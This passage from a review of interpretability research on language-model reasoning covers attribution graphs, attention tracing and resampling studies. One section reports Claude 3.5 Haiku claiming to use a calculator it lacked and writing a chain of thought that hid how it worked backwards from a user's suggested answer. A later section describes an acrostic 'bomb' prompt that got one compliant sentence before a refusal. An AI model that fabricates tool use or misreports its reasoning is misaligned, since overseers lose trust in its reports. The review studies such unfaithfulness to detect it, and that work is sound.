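All of this happens in one forward pass, while Haiku computes one token. Lindsey and colleagues describe the hops as reasoning steps "in its head", unlike the steps of a chain of thought. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If Haiku had written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", each token would have had its own graph, and the written "Texas" would have been an input when Haiku computed later tokens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced individual tokens in arithmetic reasoning that Haiku wrote out, but the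 Dallas graph explains only why "Austin" followed that prompt.

### How much the interventions confirm

Some of these tests were almost certain to succeed. During an intervention, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and set the MLP outputs, up to a chosen layer, to their altered values. A direct effect within that range depends on the same weights the researchers used to calculate the graph's edges. Inhibiting feature A will therefore almost always weaken feature B if the graph contains an edge from A to B. Ameisen and colleagues write that this effect comes "for free", and that the real test is whether the features after B, and the output, change as the graph predicts. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is thus stronger evidence than the weakening of the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues also regard effects on the output as the most important form of validation.

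Other choices also made the experiments more likely to succeed. The researchers typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, which suggests that the features captured only part of the mechanism. But they chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects in Haiku, so they could not adjust the labels or groups to fit the results.

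In one addition problem, a testable prediction partly failed. When Haiku completed "36+59=" with 95, the graph had one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, and Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit and kept the right tens digit. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. These results fit the separation between last digit and approximate size reasonably well, but the 91 contradicts the simple account of how the model computes the last digit.

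Broader tests had mixed results as well. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same small changes to the 18-layer model and its local replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so short paths through a graph deserve more confidence than long ones.

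### Where tracing gives no answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The Dallas example shows that a language model can take an intermediate step without writing it out, but not how often models do so.

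Error nodes account for some of the failures. Haiku refused a request for malware that was written with scrambled letters, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had probably learned little about such unusual text.

Important features can also be missing from the graph because they are inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but are suppressed by features for a familiar name. A graph of active features leaves out this suppression unless the researchers already suspect it and add the inactive features themselves.

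Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. The features they label "say during" may differ from prompt to prompt, which makes it hard to establish that two prompts share a mechanism.

The fixed attention patterns cause another kind of failure. Haiku was asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, and it chose "B", for 1945. The graph correctly traced the answer to the letter B in the question, but this doesn't explain the choice, because the method leaves out how the model came to attend to B rather than to A or C.

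### Adding attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap a few months later. The weight that a head gives to an earlier position depends on a score:

score = x(current)ᵀ · W · x(earlier)

where W combines two of the head's weight matrices. If each x is a sum of features, a bias and an error, the score expands into a sum of terms, each for one pair of items. A pair of features i and j with activations a and directions v contributes a(i) × a(j) × v(i)ᵀWv(j). The researchers can then list the pairs that contributed most. They also calculate how much of each edge in the graph passed through each head, so they know which heads to examine.

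In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens for 1945. They tended to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on B and activating them on A or C, and report that the results supported it.

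They also studied a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". Certain heads attended to the first "Sally" partly because it carried a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed that feature from what those heads compared, Haiku suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, so they suspect that other heads had been compensating, as in the hydra effect.

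This extension uses sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream into features at each layer but do not replace the MLP computation. The effects of features through MLP layers are therefore no longer linear, so an edge may hold only very close to the prompt being studied. The method also explains each position's score separately, even though positions compete for a head's attention. A head may attend to position B because the scores for positions A and C are low, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) have since released an interactive tool for investigating individual attention heads.

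### Open tools and cost

Researchers outside Anthropic can now produce these graphs. According to its PyPI page, the open library *circuit-tracer* computes and displays a graph and lets users set features to any value to see how the output changes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, reported that users of the website Neuronpedia had generated over 7,000 graphs. They also described a replication of the Dallas example in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Gemma used the same two hops through Texas, with shortcuts alongside, so the finding is not limited to Haiku.

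Training the transcoder takes more compute than any other step. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with two million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and that one with five million features for the nine-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released an open library for training transcoders and used it to train a cross-layer transcoder for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the storage for the run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. They still say that cross-layer transcoders require a lot of computing resources, and their graphs still hold attention fixed.

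The computation needed to build the graphs matters more for reasoning models, because each graph covers one token and a reasoning trace can run to thousands. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) judge that full circuits for long traces would take too much computation, so they trace only selected tokens in each sentence.

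### Whose concepts are in the graph?

Labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital" come from the researchers. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that features, circuits and graphs are surrogates. Making a model legible requires imposing abstractions on it, which readers can then mistake for the model's own concepts. Pafla and colleagues accept that surrogates can be useful for analysis and debugging, but object mainly to presenting them to users as explanations.

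The way researchers train a transcoder can also affect what the graph contains. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines a toy model whose true circuit is known. In that model, a cross-layer transcoder could turn a computation with several hops into a sum of single hops and still match the model's behaviour. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but the same error could make the direct route from Dallas to Austin look more important in the Dallas graph than it is. It would not explain why Texas appears there, because this kind of error hides intermediate hops.

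The natural reply to both criticisms is that the researchers intervened on Haiku itself. If "Texas" were only the researchers' label, replacing those features with the California ones should not have produced "Sacramento". This is a strong reply to the charge that the features have nothing to do with the model, but a weaker one to the charge that the analyst chose the units, because interventions can support more than one way of dividing up the same computation.

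For example, the graphs for "36+59=" contain what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that models place numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. When they kept only the directions needed for that description, a model retained much of its performance on addition. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues concede that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures into separate features, since training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. The lookup table and the helix may well be two descriptions of one mechanism, but the graph and the interventions that largely confirmed it gave no reason to suspect a helix.

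## What internal studies have found about written reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues traced three arithmetic examples in Haiku's written reasoning. These examples are the strongest evidence so far that a model's internals can explain a line in a chain of thought.

### Three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku

In one example, Haiku had to compute the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph showed it taking the square root of 64 to get the 8 in 0.8. The written reasoning matched what the model did at this step.

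In another case, Haiku needed cos(23423), which it can't work out directly. It had no calculator, but it wrote that it had used one and gave a number. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true. They add that a graph can miss computation. For instance, Haiku may have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

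In the last example, Haiku had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Features for the suggested 4 and for the 5 activated features for dividing by 5, which led to 0.8. Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer to the value that would produce it. The written text reverses this order, presenting the cosine as the starting point and the product as the result. The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 wouldn't by itself make a reader suspicious.

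The graphs differ in where the number came from. In the square root problem, the 8 came from the 64, and in the last example, the number came from the user's 4. In the calculator example, the graph showed no calculation leading to the number. This is the weakest of the three results because the graph is incomplete and could have missed a calculation.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the backwards calculation by inhibiting each group of features in it. Inhibiting the "4", "5" or "divide by 5" features moved Haiku's response away from 0.8, and inhibiting the "say 8" features made responses beginning with 8 less likely. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, Haiku consistently wrote a chain for the cosine problem that ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, it still got 8 and reached the correct final answer every time, though its chain sometimes included second-guessing.

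Anyone who can edit the prompt could run the test with different suggestions, and its result alone shows that the chain of thought for the cosine depends on the hint. The graph also shows that Haiku divided the user's answer by 5 and gave the result as the cosine. A change in the final answer could not have established how the hint affected the chain of thought.

But the graph doesn't show why Haiku attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to sycophancy or the use of hints were involved, but they couldn't confirm this because their method holds attention patterns fixed. They also describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they had a clear idea of what they would find before they looked. An auditor with a long trace and no particular suspicion would have a much harder job. Lindsey and colleagues suggest looking for internal signs of unfaithful reasoning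 that recur across prompts, which an automated detector could use.

### When a model reacts to its own words

Another of their cases shows how something a model has written can change what it writes next. They asked Haiku to put together the first letters of the words in a phrase, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. They also told it to answer immediately, so its response was not a chain of thought. Haiku spelled out the word, began to comply, and after one sentence wrote "However" and refused.

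The graph for the spelled-out word suggests that Haiku did not recognise the request at first. Separate features promoted different letters, and nothing in the graph combined them into the idea of a bomb. Features for making a bomb became strongly active only after Haiku had written that phrase. They then activated features for harmful requests, which combined with features for starting a new sentence to promote "However". When Lindsey and colleagues activated one of the bomb-making features earlier, on the spelled-out word, Haiku could refuse straight away.

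This partly explains why one sentence followed another. Haiku switched to refusing because of what its earlier text meant, but only after it reached the end of a sentence. A further test showed that this account is incomplete. When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero and froze the attention patterns, Haiku mostly refused without writing "However". When they kept the features at zero but let the attention patterns change, it continued to comply. An important part of the mechanism therefore seems to work through attention.

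### Why a reasoning model writes "Wait"

Claude 3.5 Haiku is not a reasoning model. Models trained to reason at length often write "Wait" partway through their reasoning, which readers naturally take as a sign that the model has noticed a possible mistake. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) looked for what produces the word in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning traces.

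Their method looks only for what that training changed. At each layer, they keep the original model's MLP and add a small transcoder, T, to make up the difference:

MLP of original model(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP of reasoning model(x)

This difference is much easier to break down than a whole MLP. In the adapter that Hu and colleagues studied most closely, an average of only 1.4 features per layer were active on each token. The combined model could write thousands of coherent tokens, and the adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that the reasoning training had added. The combined model's attention layers came from the reasoning model, so the adapter does not explain what training changed in those layers.

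They built a graph for one "Wait" in the model's reasoning about a competition problem. The problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In ordinary notation, b + 7 must divide 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 is 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must also divide 56. Because b is above 9, b + 7 is more than 16, so it must be 28 or 56, which makes the bases 21 and 49. After about 1,100 tokens, the model correctly wrote that their sum was 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait".

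The largest contributions came from features that promote words such as "wait", "hmm" and "but". These features received input directly from the embeddings of tokens in the text, and from features that are active only on formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. Earlier hesitation words also contributed, which fits a tendency to repeat a pattern already in the text. Hu and colleagues found no meaningful contribution from the "70", and no adapter features that checked the answer or expressed uncertainty. Graphs for other uses of "Wait" looked similar, including one where a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model.

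To test whether these features matter beyond a single token, Hu and colleagues selected 4,812 features that promote hesitation words and 811 that are active on the formatting tokens, which together make up 2.4% of the adapter. Removing both groups cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. They acknowledge that removing features chosen for promoting "wait" should make the word rarer. Adding the features was a better test. They added them to a hybrid with the reasoning model's attention layers and the original model's MLPs, which almost never hesitated. The formatting features alone raised the rate of "wait" to 0.2 per thousand tokens and the hesitation features alone raised it to 1.5, but both groups together raised it to 8.2.

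Removing these features left accuracy unchanged on three of four benchmarks and reduced it from 26% to 20% on the fourth, AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems. Many of the hesitations therefore contribute little to the answer, though some may help on the hardest problems.

The model's written doubts may still sometimes reflect an error it has detected. Hu and colleagues treat the original model's computation as a channel between adapter features and do not break it down, so a check there would not appear as a feature. The contributions from token embeddings might include a cue that the model has just stated an answer, which would be a sensible time to check, whether or not the answer was 70. The researchers also generated the traced response with the adapter model rather than the reasoning model itself, although suppressing the same features in the reasoning model did shorten its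 responses and slightly reduce its accuracy.

The graph also covers nothing after "Wait". The model might go on to recheck the division, reread the question or try another method, and the features that promote the word don't determine which.

### Crediting components with the final answer

Researchers can ask which components help a whole chain of reasoning reach the right answer, rather than which ones produce a single token. Ordinary attribution methods do not work well for this because correctness depends on thousands of sampled tokens, and no gradient runs directly from the correctness score back through the random sampling. Reinforcement learning on final answers has the same problem. A common solution is to use policy gradients, which make the tokens in successful chains more likely and those in unsuccessful ones less likely.

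Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, use the same calculation to score activations instead of updating weights. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient, gives component i a score that is roughly

score(i) = Σₜ hᵢ(t) × (average gradient of log p(token t) with respect to hᵢ(t)) × A(t)

Here hᵢ(t) is the component's activation when the model writes token t. The gradient measures how much a small increase in that activation would raise the token's probability, and the method averages this gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. A(t), the advantage, is positive if the result was better than expected and negative if it was worse. A component scores highly if it tends to raise the probability of the tokens in traces that turn out well.

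When Li, Zhang and colleagues set the top-ranked features of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to zero, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.0% to 28.8%. Removing random features lowered it only to 59.8%. On a test of general instruction-following, removing the top-ranked features did slightly less harm than removing random ones, so the damage was fairly specific to mathematics. The top-ranked neurons had an overlap of about 30% with those an ablation test picked out, compared with 6% for randomly chosen neurons and at most 9% for neurons ranked by other attribution methods.

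Amplifying the components had less effect. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 66.0% on MATH-500 and from 82.4% to 84.8% on GSM8K. It doubled from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024, but that test has only 30 questions, so the model answered just three more correctly. Amplifying random components added two correct answers. The largest convincing gain was on graduate-level science questions, from 24.8% to 35.4%. The evidence that the model needs these components is stronger than the evidence that they hold a general reasoning ability researchers can amplify.

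In one example, amplifying the components changed an identifiable step. A problem asked how many years a lemon tree would take to start earning money if it cost $90 to plant and brought in $7.50 a year after expenses. The unaltered model required the total profit to be at least zero and answered 12. The altered model required it to be more than zero and answered 13, which is correct. However, the method adds up each component's contributions over an entire trace and then averages them over many problems, so it had not chosen these components for their effect on that inequality. In the running example, a component that helped to produce "2x = 10" and one that helped to produce the word "so" would both get credit when the model reached 5.

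Li, Zhang and colleagues looked at where in a solution some of the features are active. One responds to explicit arithmetic, another to phrases such as "first step", and another to "Therefore" in a summary. These associations suggest what the features might do, but the ablation removed the top-ranked features together, so it can't confirm the role of any one of them.

### What a prompt with worked examples changes

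In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) tested whether chain-of-thought prompting changes a model's internal computation. They gave GSM8K problems to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. In one condition, the model saw three worked solutions before the problem, and in the other it saw only the problem. They then copied selected sparse-autoencoder features from the first condition into the second and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

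In the larger model, copying features from the prompt with worked solutions consistently made the correct answer more likely. With one version of the autoencoder, copying just two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 3.2, making it roughly 25 times as likely. In the smaller model, the effects varied widely and were often negative. Chen, Plaat and van Stein conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in large enough models.

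The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. The researchers copied features at layer 2, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The study therefore could not test whether any written step was faithful, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not trace causal effects through the reasoning process. The three examples also show the model what kind of text should follow a question, which may raise the probability of a correct answer without changing how the model reasons. Two models are also too few to locate a size threshold.

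Chen, Plaat and van Stein ranked features by how much their activation differed between the two prompts and expected the top ones to matter most. In the larger model, randomly chosen features, used as a control, often worked better. In one comparison, the gain was 4.3 for random features and 1.2 for the top-ranked ones. They infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. Alternatively, a large difference in activation may be a poor guide to causal importance. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the top-ranked features as the mechanism of chain-of-thought reasoning.

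### Solutions that the text misses

A model's activations may contain useful information that never reaches the written answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used activation patching to study this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had each model write out its reasoning on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and stored its hidden states, the contents of the residual stream after each layer. They then gave the model the same problem with an instruction to state only the final number. They replaced the hidden state at the last token of this prompt with one from the written reasoning and let the model continue.

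Llama got 84.6% of the problems right when it wrote out its reasoning and 8.7% when it answered directly. At least one patch led to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all of those where the written chain had gone wrong. Qwen's results were similar.

The 99.5% is less impressive than it looks, because Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every token of the chain at about half of the layers, and a single success was enough. For Llama, a chain of 200 tokens meant some 3,200 attempts. A model that solves most of these problems on one attempt would probably solve nearly all of them at least once in thousands of ordinary attempts. On a sample of 100 problems, they also replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of the patches still produced the right answer. Most of the successes therefore depended on what the state contained,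 but a fair number did not.

A state that leads to a correct answer when patched in may not contain the solution. One problem asks how long 720 grams of food will last three cats that each eat 60 grams twice a day. Llama's written chain left out the fact that there were three cats and gave the answer as 6 days. Mehrafarin and colleagues then patched in the state from the word "need", roughly the thirteenth token of that chain. Though instructed to give only a number, Llama wrote out a new solution that included all three cats and correctly answered 2. The finished solution seems unlikely to have been present at such an early and ordinary word. More plausibly, the patch started the model reasoning, this time correctly.

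Overall, patches that made Llama write out a full solution gave the right answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for patches that made it give only a number. States from verbs worked far more often than states from the numbers in a calculation, and states from the first quarter of a chain worked more often than later ones. We would expect the opposite if the states mainly held finished answers. Mehrafarin and colleagues describe the information in early states as oriented towards reasoning, and they found that the model needed room to write for these patches to work.

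The comparison between correct and incorrect chains is more informative than the 99.5% figure. For a randomly chosen correct chain and incorrect chain, there is an 82% chance that a larger share of patches from the correct one will work. An incorrect chain may therefore still contain states from which the model could have recovered, but fewer of them. The experiment doesn't show whether the model used any of those states in the original run, so it cannot explain why the model wrote the mistaken step.

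### Which heads act, and how they are organised

Early studies of how attention heads contribute to a chain of thought used simpler tasks. In 2024, Cabannes and others described "iteration heads", which retrieve earlier results from a chain so that the model can calculate the next one. That year, Dutta and others reported that Llama-2's processing of step-by-step problems shifted at about layer 16. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, summarise both studies as evidence that heads use the generated text as an external memory. Later researchers removed the text to see what reasoning remained without it.

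In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how models solve small logic problems. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for the value of C. The model must immediately answer "True" or "False". The researchers distinguish identifying which heads or layers carry out part of the task from explaining how the components are organised into a strategy. They argue that explanations of the strategy may transfer better between models, because the heads that do a job can change during training while the algorithm stays the same.

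One study tested four models from three families on eleven kinds of logical rule. Removing information about the facts did the most harm in the early layers, about the expression in the middle layers, and about the query in the late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt, so it does not simply follow the order of the text. Patching showed that information tends to collect at the last token of each segment before it moves on. The later layers still relied on the stated facts, and relied on them more for harder rules.

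Three groups of attention heads seemed to fit this pattern. Some mark the boundaries between segments, some gather information within a segment, and some look up the truth values. Disabling the 64 top-ranked heads from all three groups reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 96.6% to 52.2%, which is about chance level. In Mistral-7B, however, disabling random heads also reduced accuracy sharply, and in Llama-3.1-8B this test did not distinguish the three roles. The evidence that the models share a sequence of stages is therefore better than the evidence that their heads divide the work in the same way. Chen, Yan and colleagues also analysed only problems that a model answered correctly in both the original and the altered version. For Llama and Mistral, these were 35–40% of the problems.

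The researchers deliberately excluded written reasoning because a chain of thought re-enters the model as input, so any stages found around it might come from the text rather than from the model. Their result shows that the four models can organise a short deduction without writing it down. The researchers leave open whether the models use the same stages when they do write it down.

Liang and Pan studied a case in between, where a model learns from written steps but replaces them with internal ones. They used the same kind of task as the work on iteration heads. Each state is the remainder after multiplying the previous state by the next input, adding 1, and dividing by 50, so the inputs 3, 4 and 5 give the states 3, 13 and 16. They trained a small three-layer transformer with a method called CODI, which teaches the network both to write out the states and to answer after six vectors that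 replace the text.

With two calculations, the intermediate state (13 in the example) could be read from these vectors, and patching showed that the answer depended on it. The last input affected the answer through a separate, more direct route. With three calculations, both intermediate states could be read. With four or more, usually only the last one or two could, although the training text contained all of them.

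Liang and Pan explain this partly by the arithmetic of the task. If an input is 10, then states of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the network doesn't need to distinguish between them. When they used a prime number instead of 50, such shortcuts largely disappeared, the network became less accurate, and the intermediate states became harder to find or vanished. The experiment shows that a network can learn from step-by-step text without carrying out all the steps. But the network was tiny and its steps were vectors, so the result doesn't establish what a large model does when it writes its steps in words.

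### Components, tokens and steps

The main studies of language models explain different things, and most stop well short of a written step.

| Study | What it explains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Policy Gradient | Which components affect whether whole traces succeed | Which step each component helps with |
| Features in Pythia | Which features change when a prompt includes worked solutions | Anything the model goes on to write |
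| Propositional logic | How components are organised to produce a one-word answer | Whether written reasoning uses the same stages |
| Solutions in hidden states | Where a trace contains useful information | Whether the model used it in the original run |
| The "Wait" graph | One token, and how often the model hesitates | What the model does after hesitating |
| Haiku and the suggested answer | The number on which a step depends | Why the model used the suggestion |

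The account of Haiku's backwards calculation comes closest to explaining a whole step, largely because almost everything that matters in a line giving the value of a cosine is in one number. Explaining that number therefore explains most of the line. An explanation of "Wait" covers less of its sentence, because the word can open many sentences with different meanings.

Even for the cosine, the graph explains why Haiku wrote 0.8 rather than another number, but not why it gave a number instead of writing that it could not calculate cos(23423).

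## Measuring how one written step affects later ones

An attribution graph covers only the text the model produced, so it can't show what would have followed if Haiku had instead written that it had no way to calculate cos(23423). To find out, a researcher can go back to the point just before a sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and compare the results.

Bogdan and colleagues did this for whole reasoning traces, and also measured influence in two ways that rely on attention. They worked mainly with DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model. From 1,000 mathematics problems, they picked ten that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they kept one trace with a correct final answer and one with an incorrect one.

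In a post about the study, Bogdan and Macar say sentences are practical to work with because a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. The eight types of sentence have some basis in the model's activations. GPT-4o labelled the sentences, and a linear probe on the model's last layer separated the types fairly well, with a macro-F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences, and plans and expressions of uncertainty made up about 15% each.

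### Forcing an early answer

Researchers had often estimated a step's importance by stopping the model partway and making it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues also did this, adding "Therefore, the final answer is" after each sentence and collecting 100 answers. They compared these with the answers from stopping one sentence earlier. The size of the change is the sentence's forced-answer importance, which is highest for calculations.

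The method is biased towards calculations. Suppose a model writes "Let me convert the number to decimal" and works out the decimal value ten sentences later. If the researcher makes the model answer right after the plan, it has no new number to use, so its answer will probably stay the same. If she makes it answer after the calculation, the answer may change. The method then attributes the change entirely to the calculation, even if the plan made that calculation almost inevitable.

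### Counterfactual importance

Resampling avoids this by letting the model finish its reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 rollouts that keep the sentence and continue from there, and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes something else in its place. Counterfactual importance is the difference between the final answers in the two sets:

importance = Σₐ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

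Here p(a) is the share of rollouts that end in answer a when a different sentence replaces the original, and q(a) is the share when the original stays. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

In an invented case, the model answers 20 in 70% of rollouts without the sentence and 19 in the other 30%. With the sentence, it answers 20 in 20% of rollouts and 19 in 80%. The importance is

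0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.8) ≈ 0.877 − 0.294 ≈ 0.58 nats

A nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. The score would be the same if 20 were the right answer and 19 the wrong one, so a sentence can be important even if it leads the model to a wrong answer.

The 70% and 30% must come only from rollouts in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original. When the model generates a sentence again, it often writes the same thing in other words. If 60 of the 100 replacements in the example were paraphrases and led to the same mix of answers as the original, the unfiltered rollouts would divide 40% to 60%, and the importance would be only 0.10. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compare sentences with an embedding model, which turns each one into a list of numbers, and count a replacement only if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8. They chose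 0.8 because it was the median similarity, so about half of all replacements pass.

Some sentences have very few different replacements. After "2x + 3 = 13, so", for example, a model will almost always write "2x = 10". Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements. A share of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 100 rollouts and about 28 with ten.

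The method also takes a lot of compute. An average trace has 144 sentences, and each needs 100 new rollouts (the rollouts that keep one sentence are reused as those that replace the next). If the rollouts are about as long as the text they replace, one trace requires roughly 30 million tokens.

### Why plans score higher than calculations

By this measure, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, influence the answer more than calculations or recalled facts do. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had also trained on R1's output.

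Much of the explanation is that what the model writes can vary more at some steps than at others. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled plans and expressions of uncertainty, the model often wrote something with a different meaning, but when they resampled calculations, it usually wrote much the same calculation again. Planning involves choosing between routes that may lead to different answers, and the calculations that follow mostly carry out that choice.

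A model may therefore use a sentence that has low counterfactual importance. If the model doesn't write "2x = 10", it will probably write another valid step, such as "subtract 3 from both sides", which also leads to 5, so "2x = 10" scores close to zero. But when the model does write "2x = 10", it may use the 10 to calculate the 5, and would then answer 6 if the line said "2x = 12". Resampling rarely tests this, because the model rarely makes that mistake on its own.

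A sentence's position may also affect its score, since a late sentence of any type has less text after it to influence. Sentences that set up the problem come early and score moderately high, while those that state the final answer come late and score lowest.

Expressions of uncertainty had a high score, but when Hu and colleagues studied "Wait", they removed the features behind most hesitation and found no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Both results can be right, because a doubt might turn some traces towards the correct answer and others away from it, which would give it high importance but little effect on average accuracy. A sentence that reconsiders the method also contains much more than the word "Wait". In addition, Bogdan and colleagues chose problems on which the model's answer was far from settled, where any change of direction has more effect than on an easy problem.

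### From one sentence to another

The same rollouts can show how a sentence affects particular later sentences. For a sentence S and a later sentence F,

importance(S → F) = P(F appears | S kept) − P(F appears | S replaced by something different)

F counts as appearing if any sentence in the rollout has a similarity to F of at least 0.8. The score is positive if S makes F more likely and negative if S makes F less likely.

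In one trace that Bogdan and colleagues analysed, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model's plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. The model then found 187 fours and 98 eights and wrote that the difference was 89. That sentence raised the probability of "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24, and this doubt raised the probability of several later checks by about 0.25 to 0.32.

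The checks didn't help. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place when there are 49, so the right answer is 90. In one check, the model went back to the hundreds place, which was already correct.

The score of 0.24 shows that the model was more likely to express doubt after stating a result than after writing something else, but not that the number 89 in particular caused the doubt. Any result might have prompted a check at that point, and comparing a sentence that contains a result with one that doesn't cannot separate the two explanations. To separate them, a researcher would have to keep the form of the sentence and change only the number.

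### Receiver heads

Earlier sentences can affect later ones only through attention, so Bogdan and colleagues also looked for sentences that receive unusually high attention. For each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, they averaged the weights between tokens to get a weight between each pair of sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence receives from all sentences at least four places later.

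Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but in some, a few sentences receive far more than the rest. Bogdan and colleagues measure this unevenness with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few extreme values dominate a distribution, and call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. Heads that scored highly on half of the problems tended to score highly on the other half (a correlation of 0.67), so the pattern is a property of the head and not just of particular traces.

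Receiver heads attend mostly to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks, and little to calculations. The sixteen highest-scoring heads also tend to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs. But the average for randomly chosen heads is 0.45, so much of this agreement is common to attention heads in general.

To test whether the model needs receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues disabled them on 32 problems and compared the effect with disabling other heads in the same layers. The model normally got 64.1% right. Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Disabling 256 receiver heads lowered accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 52.7% for 256 other heads. The gap became clear only with 512 heads disabled, more than a quarter of the model's total, when accuracy fell to 27.7% without the receiver heads and 37.3% without the others.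 Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but the effect is modest given how many were disabled. Bogdan and colleagues suspect that long traces give the model many chances to correct errors and make up for lost components.

It is less clear that receiver heads are special to reasoning models. In the 14-billion-parameter model, these heads gave the most-attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention as in the base model. The Llama model showed no such difference.

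A sentence's position affects its score in two opposite ways. Attention weights add up to one, so as the trace grows, attention is spread over more sentences, which lowers the scores of later ones. But later sentences are also closer to the text that follows them, and heads tend to attend more to recent text, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why these effects should cancel out. They left the nearest sentences out of the average, which removes part of the second effect, and found no sign that position accounted for their results.

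### Suppressing attention to a sentence

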